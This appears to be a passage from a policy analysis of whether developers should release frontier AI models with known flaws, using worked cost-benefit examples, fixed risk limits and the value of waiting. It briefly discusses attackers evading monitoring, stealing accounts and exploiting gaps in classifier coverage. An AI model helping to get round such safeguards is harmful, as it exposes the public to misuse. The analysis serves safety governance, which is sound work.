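Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 50, *D* is 20, *A* is 30 and *m* is 0.5. The other safeguards stop half the harm, which leaves 15 units, so releasing the model with its flaw gives a net benefit of 55 units. Adding a classifier that stops 40% of the remaining harm but halves the defenders' gain would prevent 6 units of harm and lose 10 units of benefit, reducing the net benefit to 51. In this example, the developer should release the model with its flaw and without the classifier.

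Now suppose *A* is 300. The other safeguards leave 150 units of harm, and releasing the model with the flaw does 80 units of net harm. The same classifier now prevents 60 units of harm and still removes only 10 units of benefit, so it is clearly worth adding. But even with the classifier, release would do 30 units of net harm, so the developer should not release the model to the public.

The developer could still offer a restricted release. Suppose that giving the unfixed model only to vetted users keeps 14 of the defenders' 20 units of benefit and 5 of the 50 units of general benefit, and allows 5% of the 150 units of harm. The net benefit is 19 − 7.5 = 11.5 units, which is better than withholding the model from everyone.

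The table repeats the calculation for other values of *A*.

| Harm from misuse (*A*) | Release with the flaw | Fix, then release | Restricted release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 51 | 18.25 | Release with the flaw |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 16.5 | Fix, then release |
| 180 | −20 | 6 | 14.5 | Restricted release |
| 300 | −80 | −30 | 11.5 | Restricted release |
| 800 | −330 | −180 | −1 | Withhold from everyone |

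With these numbers, public release is worthwhile up to an *A* of 140 if the flaw stays open, and up to 200 if the developer fixes it. If the only alternative is to withhold the model entirely, the demand to fix the flaw or withdraw the model is right only when *A* is between 140 and 200. Below 140 the developer should release the model even with the flaw, and above 200 even a fix doesn't justify release. If restricted release is also possible, whether the public should get the model depends on whether the flaw can be fixed only when *A* is between about 107 and 149.

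A government demand can also make a bad fix worth making. In the first case, adding the classifier reduces the net good from 55 to 51. But if the government will allow the model's release only with the classifier, the developer is choosing between 51 and zero. Anthropic may have been in this position in late June, if it was right that the technique in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new.

### Putting real numbers in

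No established method exists for estimating these quantities for a frontier model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists methods that other fields use, including cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and stress-testing a choice against many possible futures, and finds that their suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

Anthropic accepts the first test in principle. The April version of its Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company aims to ensure that its models' benefits to the world outweigh their harms. Its February 2026 Risk Report has a section called "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination", but according to the contents list, that section takes up less than one of the report's 90-plus pages.

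The August report breaks the risk from misaligned models into the probability that something goes wrong, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that other measures fail to prevent. This is close to *A*(1 − *m*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. He also finds it odd that the report leaves hacking out of its main threats.

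Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the harm from hacking in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. A further multiplier depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

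They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide. For a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, they calculate that restricted access would have to reduce attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. The vetting in the third case above lets through 5% of the harm, so it would fail this test by a wide margin.

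But the $500 billion figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, the permitted share rises to 7.5%, and the same vetting is enough to meet the benchmark. The estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range, though the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The benchmark is also a rough fit, because it comes from state laws that count damage from a single incident rather than a year's total.

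Anterola and colleagues say that their calculation should inform where companies set capability thresholds but should not decide releases by itself. It has no term for benefits, so it could not weigh them against harm. The calculation is most useful as a list of what an auditor would have to measure to estimate *m*, such as how often vetting accepts the wrong people, how often attackers evade monitoring, and how easily they can steal an account.

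Benefits may be even harder to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how shipping regulators worked out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has a good safety record, and used airlines' revenue as the measure of flying's benefit. Revenue would leave out much of an AI model's benefit. For example, a volunteer who uses Fable 5 to fix a widely used program pays Anthropic a small subscription, but the fix may protect millions of computers.

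*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses a cruder method that avoids adding up harms and benefits. It bases the amount of scrutiny on how an open-weight release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This is practical because comparing two models is much easier than predicting damage in dollars. But a model released next year could be well below that year's best closed models and still be more dangerous than any model available today.

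### Rare catastrophic losses

Suppose the first case also includes a 1% chance that misuse of the model leads to a disaster that causes 10,000 units of harm, even with the other safeguards in place. This adds 100 units of expected harm, which turns a net gain of 55 into a net loss of 45. Most developers who released the model at these odds would never find out that it was a bad decision, because 99 times out of 100 the disaster would not happen.

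If the classifier reduces the chance of disaster by 40%, as it does the other harm, it prevents another 40 units, which makes it well worth adding. Even with the classifier, releasing the model would be a mistake, with a net loss of 9 units.

The decision now depends only on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. Testers can measure how often a jailbreak works, but not how often a working jailbreak ends in catastrophe. Releasing the unfixed model breaks even at a 0.55% chance of disaster. At 0.2% the release does 35 units of net good, and at 2% it does 145 units of net harm. If these are chances per year, it would take more than 500 years without a disaster to rule out a chance above 0.55% with 95% confidence from experience alone.

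Expected-value calculations are also easy to manipulate here. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 units adds the same 100 units of harm, so someone who wants a model withheld only has to imagine a large enough disaster. Someone who wants it released can do the same with benefits. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, from George Washington University, points out that new technologies can bring both extreme opportunities and extreme risks. A 1% chance that defenders use the model to prevent a 10,000-unit disaster would add 100 to *D* and cancel the loss.

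### A fixed limit on catastrophic risk

In some industries, regulators set a limit on risk that applies however large the benefits are. According to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that stops an American airliner from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year.

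A rule like this would add a test before the other two. A developer might have to show that its release adds no more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year before comparing harm with benefit. Suppose *G* is 1,000 instead of 50, and there is a 1% chance of the 10,000-unit disaster. Release has an expected net benefit of 905, but the fixed limit forbids it.

The lack of a fix matters much more under this rule. If the flaw accounts for most of the chance of catastrophe, and only a fix could bring that chance below the limit, the developer can't release the model, no matter how useful it is. The developer may still have other ways to get below the limit, such as vetting users or monitoring them more closely. But it could no longer justify a release by arguing that defenders gain more than attackers.

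Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means making every safety improvement unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Under this test, a regulator might well require the classifier in the first case. An ordinary comparison rejects it because it costs 10 units and saves 6, but a cost less than twice the saving is hardly grossly disproportionate. Critics call this approach vague and say that it leads to excessive caution.

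The best argument for a fixed limit is that people set it in advance. A company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk it turns out to pose. A limit also prevents anyone from trading the safety of the people a disaster would hit for millions of small conveniences, and it stops the accepted danger from rising a little with each release. For that reason, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that regulators and companies need a stable limit before they can judge whether a small added risk is tolerable.

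The main objection to a limit is that it requires the same unmeasurable probability as the expected-value calculation. It also creates pressure to lower the estimate, since a company that may not exceed 0.1% will be tempted to arrive at 0.09%. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate different steps towards a disaster, to make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

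Where to set the limit isn't obvious either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The choice also depends on what the limit covers. If ten models each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1%, so a limit on each model does little to control the total. US rocket launch regulators used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with one limit for all three, roughly equal to the sum of the old ones.

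Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk limits inform release decisions but not determine them. Companies would use the limits to help choose capability thresholds, which they can test more reliably. This is sensible, but it loses much of the appeal of a fixed limit, because a company that only has to consider a limit can still exceed it.

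thezvi expects companies to change even a binding threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when that seems silly, but he accepts that they sometimes have good evidence for loosening one. He argues that companies would never dare to set strict rules if they could never loosen them.

### Estimates from interested parties

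The developer usually makes the estimates because it has most of the data. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR had access to unpublished material and concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still have been very low.

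Estimates can change even when the model and its users do not. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The correction was honest, but a decision based on the earlier rating would have been overconfident.

Developers can easily overestimate *m* because they tend to test a safeguard where it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of harm in tests but covers only 80% of traffic, and attackers are spread evenly across all traffic. It actually stops 72% of the harm, so 28% remains instead of the 10% the developer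 expected. Even more would remain if attackers found the gap and used it.

A range of estimates reflects uncertainty better than a single number, and may be enough to decide. In the example, the developer should release the model with its flaw whether *A* is 10 or 45. If the range runs from 30 to 300, any of three choices could be best, depending on the true value of *A*, and the developer needs better evidence or a choice it can reverse.

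### Gains and losses for different people

Adding up harms and benefits treats a unit of harm to a hospital's patients as equal to a unit of convenience for a programmer. In the first case, customers and defenders gain 70 units, and the victims of misuse lose 15. A government might count harm to people who never agreed to the risk five times as heavily, though it couldn't calculate whether five is the right weight. The same release would then have a net benefit of −5 units.

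The developer's own gains and losses differ from society's. Suppose it collects 20% of all the benefits as revenue and expects to pay for 5% of the remaining harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. In the second case, with *A* at 300, releasing the unfixed model earns the developer 14 units and costs it 7.5, so it profits from a release that does 80 units of net harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied this problem for new technologies in general in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, and concluded that firms make inefficient choices about adopting a technology when they do not bear all the damage they cause. Making developers liable for more of the harm would bring their interests closer to society's, but even a rich company could not pay for a large enough catastrophe.

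### The value of waiting

Besides releasing a model now or never releasing it, a developer can wait. Waiting is worthwhile if the developer will learn something in the meantime that could change its decision.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that *A* is 30 and a 20% chance that it is 300, and that all the amounts are totals for one year. Releasing the flawed model now has an expected value of

0.8 × 55 − 0.2 × 80 = 28

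If three months of testing would reveal the true value of *A*, the developer could wait and release only if the news was good. It would lose a quarter of the year's benefit but avoid all of the harm:

0.8 × 55 × 0.75 = 33

Waiting is better, even though immediate release passes the first test. Waiting stays better as long as the testing takes less than about four months and ten days.

This reasoning comes from the study of investments that a company cannot undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies it to businesses adopting AI, explains that under uncertainty a company should generally require more than a positive return before making such an investment. The argument fits open weights best. With a hosted model, the developer could release at once and withdraw the model after three months if the findings were bad, for an expected value of 40. This is better than waiting, provided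 that ordinary use reveals as much as testing would and that no disaster happens in those three months.

A pause is useful only if someone uses it to learn something. During the eighteen days of export controls in June, Anthropic compared the model with weaker ones, but apparently no one ran the more informative test on hard, unpatched software.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) build a theoretical model in which people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. In the model, a company may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm, and nobody can scale the technology back down. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. For Fable 5, this might mean opening a dangerous ability to more accounts each month unless tests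 or incidents gave a reason to stop.

Waiting can also reduce the harm itself. The newsletter mtslive argued after Fable 5's return that releasing Mythos without any safeguards would have been much less risky by then than in February, because defenders had since patched software. If *A* starts at 300 and falls by 20% a month, releasing the unfixed model becomes worthwhile after four months. But *A* falls only if people install patches faster than attackers find new targets, and most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported in open-source software were still unpatched in November. mtslive suggests widening access as key software becomes more secure, first to Glasswing members, then to all security teams and finally to the public.

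In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) calculated how long such a head start should last. In their model, defenders do best when they get a better AI system before attackers do. Giving it to both sides at the same time hardly helps defenders because, unlike attackers, they also have to test and publish a patch and wait for users to install it. Withholding it from both sides doesn't help them either.

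In the calculation for Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, but the calculation does not include safeguards like Fable 5's.

The 24-week head start is much less certain than the general advice to let defenders go first, which held in at least 80% of simulations for every pair of successive models that Landolt and colleagues examined. The best head start was 24 weeks with two vulnerabilities but only 12 with one, and real software has thousands. The skills of each AI model are also guesses, made by copies of GPT-5.1 playing five security experts. The best length also depends on the loss from each week of delay, which the researchers had to assume. A developer that counts its own lost sales in that loss may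 choose a head start that is too short for everyone else.

Delaying a release postpones its benefits, and uncertainty about the rules can also discourage people from developing useful products. Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. A government that orders a developer to wait can limit this effect by saying what evidence it is waiting for and when it will decide.
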